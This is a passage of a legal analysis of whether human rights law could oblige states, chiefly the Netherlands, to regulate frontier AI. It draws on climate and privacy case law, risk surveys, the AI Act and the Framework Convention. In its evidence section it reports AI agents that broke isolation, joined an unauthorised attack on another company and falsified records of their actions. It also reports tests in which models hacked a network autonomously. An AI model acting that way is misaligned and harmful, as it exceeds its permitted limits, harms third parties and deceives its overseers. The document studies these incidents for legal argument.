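A new advisory opinion is a more realistic aim. A single OAS member can request one, whereas a request to the International Court of Justice needs a majority vote, and the United States could not veto the OAS member's request. The Commission can also submit a request within its field of competence. Requests can concern subjects other than the environment. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Función Consultiva* records that Mexico asked in November 2022 about the effects of private arms companies on human rights. That request is closer to AI misuse than the climate one, because in both cases the harm depends on what other people do with a company's product.

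Colombia's government would have to phrase its questions carefully. The Court may refuse a request that is a disguised dispute between parties, is meant to obtain a ruling on a case in the national courts or would require the judges to settle facts. It would probably refuse to say whether OpenAI had endangered Colombians, because that is a dispute between parties, or how probable extinction is, because that is a question of fact. Colombia could instead ask what the right to life requires of a state when credible evidence suggests that private AI systems could cause mass deaths at home or abroad. It should name biological and cyber attacks, or the Court might answer only in general terms. The judges can also rewrite the questions, as they did in the climate case.

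A limited search up to early December 2026 found no request for an opinion on AI. The Commission has started to examine the subject. It held a regional hearing on AI and human rights at its 192nd session, which TEDIC's *Artificial intelligence and human rights* describes. Electronic Frontier Foundation and ARTICLE 19 submitted *Aportación técnica en el marco de la audiencia temática regional* (2025) to the hearing. The Commission's special rapporteur for freedom of expression later held a consultation, and the Argentine research centre CELE responded with *Contribución del Centro de Estudios en Libertad de Expresión a la Consulta* (2026). Work on AI in the region has tended to concentrate on more familiar rights. For example, *Innovación tecnológica y derechos humanos* lists privacy, free expression, equality and due process among the most pressing issues.

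An opinion on AI could arrive within a few years. The Court took twenty months to answer Colombia's environmental request and about thirty to publish its climate opinion. If the AI opinion required states to license or test dangerous systems, judges in countries such as Mexico and Colombia would have to take that into account. Each country could set conditions for selling a model to its own population, though neither could order a developer in California to stop training it.

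## The SyRI ruling: from rights review of software to a duty to regulate AI

The climate rulings apply to AI only by analogy, but judges have applied human rights law directly to software. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague, where the association would bring the example claim, set aside the legislation behind SyRI, a system that searched government records for possible welfare fraud. The court held that the legislation violated Article 8 of the Convention, largely because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. An AI claimant can use some of that reasoning, but the State operated SyRI itself, whereas the association complains that the State has failed to restrain private companies.

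### How SyRI worked

SyRI is short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication". Public bodies in the Netherlands had linked their records to look for fraud since the early 2000s. In one early project they compared water consumption with the living arrangements that people on social assistance had declared. Parliament gave SyRI a basis in legislation from 2014. According to The Hague District Court (2020), a project ran as follows:

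1. At least two public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax administration, asked the social affairs minister to apply SyRI and supplied their records. The rules allowed 17 categories of data, including work, taxes, housing, education, debts and health insurance. The judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them.
2. A separate agency replaced names and addresses with codes and compared the records with a risk model. The model awarded points for each warning sign, and rarer signs scored more. One published example was a person who had several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and had registered multiple vehicles in a short time.
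3. If the score reached a fixed threshold, the agency restored the person's identity and passed the data to a government inspectorate, whose analysts decided whether the case deserved investigation.
4. The minister sent a risk report to the bodies that had requested the project. Police and prosecutors could also ask for it. The minister could keep the report for two years, and the law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned.

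The State confirmed at the hearing that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Several civil society organisations sued, including the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists and the campaign group Privacy First. The trade union federation FNV joined them. Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, submitted a brief supporting them. He wrote that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society", according to the American Society of International Law.

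### Why the legislation failed

Article 8(2) allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of the listed aims and is necessary in a democratic society. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life. The judges accepted that combating fraud was a legitimate and pressing aim, and said that the government should use new technology to do it. They did not decide whether the legislation was clear enough to count as a legal basis. The legislation failed the necessity test because it did not strike a fair balance between the benefit to society and the intrusion into people's lives.

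The main problem was secrecy. The State would not disclose the risk model or the warning signs, because people might then change their behaviour to avoid detection. As a result, the parties disagreed about what SyRI was: the claimants described it as deep learning and data mining, while the State called it a simple decision tree. The Hague District Court said that it could not check the State's description. It still accepted, based on what ministers had told parliament, that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation left room for it.

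The judges also could not tell how the inspectorate had validated the model, and they did not see how anyone could contest a risk report without knowing what had produced it. Alston and the claimants had argued that SyRI stigmatised poor neighbourhoods. The judges found a risk that it would link people to fraud because of low income or an immigrant background. They could not verify from the legislation whether the State had dealt with that risk, but they did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

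SyRI also lacked independent review. Each public body decided for itself whether a project needed its data, and no independent body assessed the combined effect beforehand. The committee that advised the minister consisted of bodies with their own interest in catching fraud. The State had assessed the privacy risks of the legislation as a whole but not of each project, and it could not explain why, although there had apparently been only five projects since the legislation took effect.

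A UN press release, reprinted in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), says that the judges ordered an immediate halt to SyRI. That was the practical result, but the court formally declared only that the relevant provisions had no binding effect for the successful organisations and the people they represented. The judges refused to order the State to destroy the data it had collected. The State did not appeal, so no higher Dutch court has reviewed the reasoning. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* predicts that the decision will resonate far beyond the Netherlands, though courts elsewhere are free to disregard it.

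### A special responsibility for new technology

The judges said that the Netherlands has a "special responsibility" under Article 8 when it applies new technologies. They took the phrase from *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a December 2008 judgment by the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights. British police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of one person who had been acquitted of attempted robbery and another whose harassment case prosecutors had dropped. The law allowed the police to keep such data indefinitely.

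Britain argued that other countries' stricter rules had little relevance because it was ahead of them in using DNA against crime. The European Court of Human Rights replied that a state claiming a pioneer role in developing new technologies "bears special responsibility for striking the right balance". It also found that other European states had largely agreed on limits, which narrowed Britain's margin of appreciation.

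The Hague District Court acknowledged that the Netherlands had not claimed to be a pioneer and that keeping DNA was a different kind of intrusion. It applied the idea anyway, because technology was developing quickly and people could hardly judge how a system like SyRI affected their private lives.

The sentence in *S. and Marper* probably does not cover a government that encourages companies to develop AI, though the association might argue that it does because it refers to the "development" of technology. Britain was using the DNA database itself, and the Dutch judges wrote about a state "applying" new technologies. In both cases the special responsibility made it harder for a state to justify something it had done, and did not oblige it to do anything new. The Registry of the European Court of Human Rights, its administrative staff, put the sentence at the head of an overview of the case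 law relevant to AI, *Background paper for the Judicial Seminar 2025* (2024). But the paper does not bind the Court, and the Registry expressly avoided anticipating how the judges will decide AI cases.

### What the association could take from SyRI

The judges heard organisations that represented the general interest, under the same provision that had let Urgenda sue. They turned away two writers who had sued alongside the organisations. The writers had serious concerns about SyRI but had shown no concrete connection between it and their own lives.

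The ruling also helps answer the objection that judges do not understand the technology. The Indian Supreme Court gave its lack of expertise as a reason for leaving AI guidelines to the government. The judges in The Hague were not experts either and had not seen the risk model, but they could still ask whether anyone independent was able to check it. The association should present its case the same way. A judge may be unable to decide whether a frontier model could help someone make a pathogen, but can find out whether the Dutch government has verified what developers tell it.

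Secrecy would harm the State's case less in the example claim than it did in SyRI. Both sides in SyRI agreed that the system interfered with private life, so the State had to justify the interference, and it could not do so while withholding the model. In the example claim, the association would first have to establish that the State had a duty to act. Only then could it argue that a government cannot show its protection is adequate if it relies on safety tests it has never seen. The State would answer that the secrets belong to the companies. It could add that the SyRI judges based their demand for transparency partly on European data protection law, which does not require companies to prove that their models are safe.

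The association should not expect the court to obtain the test results for it, either. The SyRI claimants asked for the risk models used in two projects, and the judges refused, partly because a separate procedure in the administrative courts was available.

The remedy is a bigger obstacle. In SyRI the judges only had to set legislation aside, and parliament could then pass a better law or none at all. The association, by contrast, complains that a law is missing. If a judge found the existing rules on AI inadequate and set them aside, people would have less protection.

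SyRI would apply directly if the State used frontier AI, for instance by giving an AI agent access to linked tax and benefit records. The association could then demand independent testing before the State deployed the agent. If a court agreed and ordered the State to buy only independently tested systems, some developers might accept testing to keep the government as a customer, but the order would not apply to models sold to anyone else.

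### A missing law that breached Article 8

Two days before *S. and Marper*, the Strasbourg Court decided a case much closer to the association's complaint. In March 1999 somebody placed an advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old Finnish boy. It described his appearance, linked to a page with his picture, and claimed that he wanted a sexual relationship with a boy his age or older. The boy found out when a man emailed him to suggest a meeting.

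The boy's father asked the police to find whoever had placed the advertisement. The internet provider refused to identify its customer because the law protected the confidentiality of telecommunications. The Finnish courts could not order disclosure because the exceptions for criminal investigations did not cover the offence, malicious misrepresentation.

In *Case of K.U. v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Finland had violated Article 8. Finland pointed out that a private individual had done the harm. The judges replied that the state may have to protect private life even between individuals, and that the legislature had to provide a framework for reconciling confidentiality with protecting victims. Finland had no such framework until it changed the law in 2004, which was too late to help the boy. The Court awarded him €3,000.

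This closes part of the gap that SyRI leaves, because the breach was the legislature's failure to act, and it concerned what private people did with a new technology. Finland also asked the judges to consider that internet use was only beginning to grow quickly in 1999. They took this into account but held that people already knew criminals could exploit the internet's anonymity. They cited work by the Council of Europe, including recommendations on computer crime adopted in 1989 and 1995. The association could likewise cite the Bletchley Declaration to show that AI is no longer too new for the State to have noticed its dangers.

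But the rule Finland lacked in *K.U.* was a small one, allowing a court to order a provider to identify a suspect, and most European countries had such a rule by the time of the judgment. The Court said that the rule against disproportionate burdens from *Osman* also limits what can be required of the legislature. A licensing system for frontier AI would be a far larger burden, and the association could not point to similar systems in most of Europe. The boy in *K.U.* had also already been harmed, and everyone agreed on what the harm was.

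The duty in *K.U.* was to make it possible to identify and prosecute an offender. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a law requiring companies to keep records of who uses their models, so that the police could trace someone who used one to attack a hospital. Such a law would help against misuse, but it would not require anyone to test a model before release. It would also do little about loss of control, where there may be no offender to identify.

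The association could go further and argue that the State must act before a company publishes a model's weights. After publication, no provider can record who uses the copies, and the police may never find the attacker, so the State could no longer provide the protection that *K.U.* requires. This is probably the best argument for a licence based on the judgment. But anonymous websites raised a similar problem, and the Court did not require Finland to license or restrict them. It stressed that users need a guarantee of privacy and free expression, though not an absolute one.

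Later cases have followed *K.U.* without extending it that far. The European Court of Human Rights paper describes *Volodina v. Russia (no. 2)* (2021), in which a man created fake social media profiles of his former partner, put a tracking device in her handbag and sent her death threats. Russia violated Article 8 because its authorities had the legal tools to prosecute him but did not investigate effectively or consider how to protect her from further harassment. The paper adds that the possible use of AI for such abuse needs urgent attention. A woman whose former partner used AI to make sexual images of her would therefore have a good claim if Dutch law left her unprotected. But her case would concern a known victim and a known kind of abuse, so it would not establish a duty to prevent catastrophes.

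### Facial recognition and the cases since

*Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) was the first judgment by an international court on whether facial recognition complies with human rights. Nikolay Glukhin held a peaceful one-man demonstration on the Moscow underground without notifying the authorities in advance. The police found pictures of it on Telegram that did not name him, and identified him in less than two days. Several days later they arrested him on the underground, where cameras could recognise faces in real time.

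Russian law did not require the police to record their use of facial recognition, so Glukhin could not prove that they had used it on him. The judges accepted that they had, because Russia offered no other explanation for how quickly the police had found him and its legal arguments implied that they had used the cameras. In this respect *Glukhin* is more helpful to claimants than SyRI, because the judges inferred what had happened from the State's silence. The association could ask for a similar inference if the Dutch government refused to say whether it had assessed a particular danger, but not about facts that only a developer in California knows.

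The Court found violations of Article 8 and of freedom of expression under Article 10. It said that facial recognition requires detailed rules and strong safeguards against abuse, and that using it in real time requires the strongest justification. Russia had shown no limits on when the police could use it, no authorisation procedure and no supervision. Cocito (2024) observes in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the judgment treats facial recognition as highly intrusive but not inherently incompatible with fundamental rights. The association could adapt this approach by asking for rules and supervision rather than a ban on frontier AI, although the case concerned police conduct.

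These privacy cases also limit what the association can reasonably demand. A government could try to prevent AI misuse by scanning everyone's chatbot conversations for signs of an attack, but *S. and Marper* and *Glukhin* would require it to justify that intrusion and restrict it by law. Testing models before release interferes much less with users' private lives, which is a good reason for the association to direct its demands at developers.

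A limited search up to early December 2026 found no Strasbourg judgment from 2025 or 2026 on AI or algorithms. The nearest cases concern secret surveillance. Strasbourg Observers, a blog on the Court's case law, discusses *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (February 2026), about spying on civil society. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 8* lists *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (April 2026) among recent cases. It concerns a security agency that refused to say whether it held intelligence on the applicants. Like SyRI, both cases are about what a state did with information.

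The Council of Europe's *Handbook on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is mostly about AI in public services such as courts, policing and welfare, but it also covers states' obligations to regulate and supervise businesses. It says that the European Convention on Human Rights applies to AI even in areas that the newer convention on AI does not cover. The handbook is guidance for government officials and does not predict how the Court will rule. The association could cite it if the State argued that the European Convention does not cover private AI companies.

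## Proving that the risk is serious enough

In *Urgenda* the State did not dispute the climate science, and Dutch civil courts treat a fact as established if one party asserts it and the other does not properly contest it. Urgenda therefore never had to prove that warming was dangerous. In the example claim, the State would contest nearly everything the association said about catastrophic risk, and the association would have to rely on experts who disagree with one another.

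### What governments had already approved

Governments rarely dispute climate science in court, because they have approved the IPCC's summaries of it. For each IPCC report, hundreds of scientists assess the published research. Delegates from the member governments then go through the summary for policymakers with the authors, line by line, until no delegate objects to the wording. The authors can block a sentence that misrepresents the research. A government that disputed the summary in court would contradict its own delegates.

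The IPCC also gives fixed meanings to words of probability. "Likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. The 2021 report describes its most basic finding, that people have warmed the planet, as "unequivocal". Judges could adopt such statements without choosing between experts.

Governments have approved nothing comparable about AI. The association would have to look instead at how courts treat dangers that are still in dispute.

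### A reactor, a collider and a power station

In the 1970s Germany was building a fast-breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar near the Dutch border. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site asked the courts to revoke a construction permit. The regional appeal court doubted that the Atomic Energy Act was specific enough for such a dangerous technology. The German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act in *Kalkar Case 1* (1978).

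The judges in the SNR 300 case held that the authorities may license a reactor even if they cannot exclude future damage with absolute certainty. But an accident must be as unlikely as possible, and the worse its consequences would be, the less likely it must be. Where reasonable doubts about a danger are possible, every branch of the state must make every effort to recognise it in time. Parliament may also have to reconsider its decision if unforeseen developments call it into question. The judges would not predict where breeder technology might lead, because they had no legal criteria for doing so, and politicians settled that question. Marth records in *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte* that the builders finished the reactor in 1985, but it never received an operating licence, and the project ended in 1991.

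The association could use the idea that the worse the consequences would be, the less probable they need to be. However, the court was upholding an existing licensing law, the Atomic Energy Act, which already made operators take "every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". It did not have to decide whether parliament must pass such a law.

The German Federal Constitutional Court (2010) refused to hear a case brought by a woman who feared that CERN's new particle collider near Geneva would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. She lived in Zurich and thought that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left. She wanted Germany, as a CERN member state, to press for a limit on the collider's energy until experiments had disproved the danger.

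The outcome makes the decision look useless for an AI claim, but much of the reasoning is favourable. The judges applied these rules:

1. The greater the possible harm to life, the less probable it has to be before the state must act.
2. If a scientific project might cause a disaster of apocalyptic scale, current science and technology must practically exclude that outcome.
3. The state must take suitable precautions if there is a comprehensible possibility of catastrophe that scientists discuss or that specialists cannot completely exclude.
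4. Hypothetical chains of events beyond such reasonable doubts are a residual risk, which everybody in a technological society has to bear.
5. Whoever demands protection must first explain coherently how the danger would arise, however terrible it would be.

The complainant failed on the last rule. In the translation given in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), she was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come ...". Some of her theories were unpublished, and even the few scientists who shared her concern claimed only that nobody had refuted her theories. The judges expected her to address the counterarguments and describe a chain of events that others could check. Otherwise anyone could stop any experiment by inventing a disaster. They distinguished Kalkar because nobody in that case doubted that deadly radioactivity existed, and the only dispute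 was whether engineers could contain it. Vice's *CERN Is Not Creating World-Destroying Black Holes, Court Rules* reports that a court in Münster later rejected her claim too.

The risk of AI misuse resembles the risk in Kalkar, because nobody disputes that pathogens are deadly. Loss of control is harder to classify. Many researchers discuss it in published work, which satisfies the third rule. But some of them argue that a sufficiently capable system would behave well in every test until it could no longer be stopped. If so, good test results are no evidence that a system is safe. The German judges would probably object that nobody can check the researchers' claim.

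The European Court of Human Rights required more proof in *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997). People living near the Mühleberg nuclear power station opposed an extension of its operating licence. No court could review the government's decision to grant the extension, so they relied on the right to a court under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They lost by twelve votes to eight. The Court said they had not proved that the plant put each of them in danger that was serious, specific and, most importantly, imminent, so the connection between the licence and their right to physical safety was too remote. Judge Pettiti, dissenting with six other judges, asked whether people had to be irradiated before they could go to court.

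Three years later, the applicants in *Athanassoglou* had a technical report on the safety of another Swiss plant. According to the legal database Lexploria, the Court saw no material difference from the earlier case, because the report did not show that the danger to the applicants was specific and imminent. The Dutch State would quote both judgments, but they concern access to a court, which the association already has, and not the duty to protect life. The Dutch Supreme Court's test, a "sufficiently genuine possibility" of harm, is closer to the German approach.

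### International reports and surveys

The nearest equivalent to an IPCC report is the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley summit, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has chaired it since then. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. The Netherlands was among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel, so the Dutch State would find it awkward to dismiss the report. But its writers had full control of the text, so the wording does not bind any government.

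The report found that several developers had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. It said that current systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control and that experts disagreed about how likely that was to change. It gave no probability of catastrophe. The association could use the report to show that scientists take both dangers seriously, though the State could quote the passage on disagreement.

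The UN General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 to summarise research on civilian AI without recommending policy. Its members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's UN connection may impress a court, but governments do not approve its findings line by line.

People turn to surveys for estimates of the probability. Druzin and colleagues cite one from 2022 in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A larger 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts received answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15 per cent of those contacted. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

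Another result from the same survey would help the State's lawyers. Other respondents gave a median probability of 10 per cent to such an outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. A narrower event cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording of the question, or chance differences between the groups, must have affected the answers.

Forecasters disagree as well. In a 2022 tournament, specialists gave a median 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and people with a strong record of predicting world events gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress. The specialists gave an 8.6 per cent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the successful forecasters gave 2.3 per cent. Two companies' models reached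 that standard in July 2025. This makes the lower estimate of extinction less reassuring, but does not show that the higher one is right.

### What developers and testers have found

Developers' warnings carry some weight as evidence because they invite regulation of the developers themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released a model under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. OpenAI later wrote that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model has that capability if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

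The State would reply that such warnings also advertise a powerful product. "Cannot rule out" describes the limits of a company's tests and does not indicate how likely anyone is to be harmed.

Independent testers have since supplied better evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, built a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. In April, the AI Security Institute had found that the best model completed an attack on an easier network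 in only three of ten attempts.

This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability and of rapid progress. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. But the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the attackers a head start. The results therefore apply more to a stolen model, or one whose developer has published its weights, than to the product customers use. The association would also need a hospital or grid engineer to explain how an intrusion could lead to deaths, because entering an office network is not enough to kill anyone.

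The best evidence on loss of control is the inquiry into the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from another organisation to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on another company, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how an automated test would score them. Some also worked on falsifying records of their actions. The investigators found successful falsification, all of it minor, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

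These findings weaken the objection that nobody can check claims about deceptive AI, since investigators have now documented attempts at deception. But OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could redact non-public information, and there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools they considered often unreliable. METR accepted no payment, but it did accept free use of OpenAI's models.

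A judge would want to know whether the agents would have gone on if people's lives had been at stake, and the inquiry did not settle that. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation should cover whether agents would be willing to do something worse and whether particular training caused the behaviour. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". The association could call the investigator as a witness, but this opinion, though informed, goes further than the inquiry's findings.

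### The sceptics

The State would have capable experts of its own. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the view that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

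Their argument exposes a weak point in many accounts of extinction, which move quickly from a very capable system to one that controls the world. Kapoor and his co-authors also see a growing gap between tasks that a computer can easily check and open-ended work. When they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. This is a reason to doubt that AI will soon improve itself without human help, though they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

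It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an attacker can easily tell whether an intrusion has worked. Slow institutions do not help there either, because if a hospital takes two years to replace its software, attackers can exploit the flaws in the old software throughout that time.

These experts would not support a government that did nothing, either. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. A lawyer for the association could ask them in court what the Netherlands has done to build it. Their answer might help the association win an order to prepare hospitals and power companies. But it would weaken the case for a licence, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available whatever one country does.

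### Comparing the risk with a chemical plant

Dutch planning law limits the risk that plants handling hazardous substances may pose to nearby homes, schools and hospitals. An accident at the plant may have at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a person who stayed continuously and unprotected at one of these places.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, 74 years from the end of 2026. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)^74 = 0.95, so *p* is about 0.0007, or 7 in 10,000. Extinction would kill everybody, so each resident of the Netherlands would face that chance, which is about 700 times the limit for a plant. Even the forecasting tournament's 0.38 per cent gives a yearly chance about 50 times the limit. The chance of extinction by 2100 would have to be below about 1 in 13,500 to come within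 the limit.

A court may refuse to make this comparison. Engineers calculate the risk from a plant using records of how often tanks leak and valves fail, combined with models of how gas spreads. Nobody has such records for the loss of control over advanced AI. Surveying another thousand researchers would measure their beliefs more precisely, but it wouldn't bring the estimate closer to the true frequency. Judges accept some expert estimates, such as a surgeon's view of a patient's chances, but surgeons have seen many similar patients recover or die.

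The figures also measure different things. The 5 per cent in the 2023 survey covers both extinction and permanent disempowerment, which people might survive. Respondents were not asked to spread the risk evenly over the years. The legal limit applies to one plant, whose danger disappears if it closes, while the surveyed risk comes from every developer worldwide.

The association should therefore not offer the calculation as proof, but could use it to question the State. If the State considers the extinction risk as tolerable as the risk from a chemical plant, it must believe that the median researcher's estimate is several hundred times too high. A judge could ask who in the government reached that conclusion and how they did so.

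For misuse, the association can offer better numbers. Criminals already attack hospitals, and public authorities record many of the incidents. An expert could use those records to estimate how much a model with Astra's abilities would add to the risk. The State's expert would produce a lower figure, but judges often deal with such disagreements.

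## Saying what the state must do

A court that accepts that the danger is serious must still decide how much protection the State owed and whether the State provided less. In *Urgenda*, *Neubauer* and *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the judges worked from targets that governments had already endorsed or adopted, so they could find a shortfall without making climate policy themselves.

Governments have not agreed on any such target for AI, so the association needs another standard. Someone other than the court must have set it, and it must be specific enough to show that the Netherlands falls short.

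### The AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the most obvious candidate because it is binding and detailed. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

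These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In July 2026 a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus amended the Act. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for many high-risk uses, including AI in critical infrastructure, until 2 December 2027, but did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. It also gave the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models, sole supervision of systems that a developer builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

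Enforcement has started slowly. The AI Office had 36 staff in its evaluation unit when its powers took effect (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents from a company blog post (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms, but lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such cases (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission was still questioning both companies in late November (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

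The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the developers can argue that this exemption covers the escape of OpenAI's agents, which happened during a test. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent on the open internet is in the real world. If the developers are right, the Act is weakest inside the companies before release, where the danger of losing control may be greatest.

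A more basic defect of the Act as a standard is that it requires developers to assess and reduce their risks without specifying how much risk is too much. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply, covers the same dangers the association names (biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control) but leaves each developer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Act also mainly regulates companies, so if OpenAI breaks it, the Netherlands has not necessarily done anything wrong. The State can say that it meets the standard simply by leaving the matter to the Commission.

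The Act does give the State some duties. Member states had to name a single contact point for supervising the Act by 2 August 2025, and only eight had reported doing so by March 2026, according to 高. If the Netherlands was late, the association could add that to its complaint about neglected rules, though a missing contact point is only remotely connected to a catastrophe.

### The Framework Convention on AI

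The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, looks more suitable because it is addressed to states. Article 16 requires each party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights. These measures must take account of how severe and probable the harm is, and must require testing before first use "where appropriate" (Council of Europe 2024).

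Campaigners for a ban would quote Article 16(4), which obliges each government to assess the need for "a moratorium or ban or other appropriate measures" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The government itself decides which uses qualify, and it may choose a milder measure than a ban. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) adds that governments should consider a ban only if the risk is unacceptable, and should first look for ways to reduce the risk. Because the article refers to uses, it applies more readily to a system that scores citizens than to the training of a model with thousands of possible uses.

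The negotiators disagreed about private companies. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, had always wanted the treaty to cover them. The final text requires each party to "address" the risks from private companies, but lets it choose between applying the treaty's principles to those companies and taking "other appropriate measures". In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) compared the published drafts and concluded that the negotiators had weakened protection, partly by regulating companies only indirectly. The treaty also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. Its research exclusion is narrower than the AI Act's in one respect, because it does not apply if testing could interfere with human rights.

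The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. A Council of Europe leaflet lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union in May 2026. The Netherlands has not signed separately, but the EU's ratification will bind it once the treaty takes effect. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a record in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. A Dutch claimant who cites the treaty would therefore mostly have to rely on the Act's requirements.

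The treaty is most useful for interpreting the European Convention on Human Rights. The association could cite it as evidence of common ground among states, and Stoyanova argues that its principles can guide human rights law as it develops. The State would answer that, according to the explanatory report, the treaty creates no new human rights obligations. The association could reply that if the treaty only applies existing obligations to AI, then a state already has to identify and assess the risks from AI. This is a fair argument for requiring assessment, but it does not establish a required level of safety.

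### Promises and thresholds

The ministerial statement from the Seoul summit in May 2024 went further than the Bletchley Declaration. In it, the Netherlands, 26 other countries and the EU recognised that governments had a role in working with companies to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. Their examples included a model that meaningfully helped non-state actors make biological weapons and a system able to evade human oversight.

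This is the closest thing to an accepted goal for AI. It is not binding, and the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. The association could still ask the State which thresholds it has worked out since Seoul. If it has worked out none, it has left unfinished a task it accepted, which is some evidence of a lack of due diligence. A missed emissions target would be much stronger evidence, because nobody can say what the AI thresholds would have required.

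Developers have filled the gap with their own thresholds. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" category for cyberattacks. These definitions are far more precise than anything governments have written, and a developer would struggle to call its own definition unreasonable. But the defendant in the example claim is the State, which never adopted them. Companies can also rewrite them. OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A judge could accept company thresholds as expert evidence of what is dangerous, but if they defined a constitutional or human rights duty, the regulated industry would be deciding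 what the State owes the public.

### Limits on computing power

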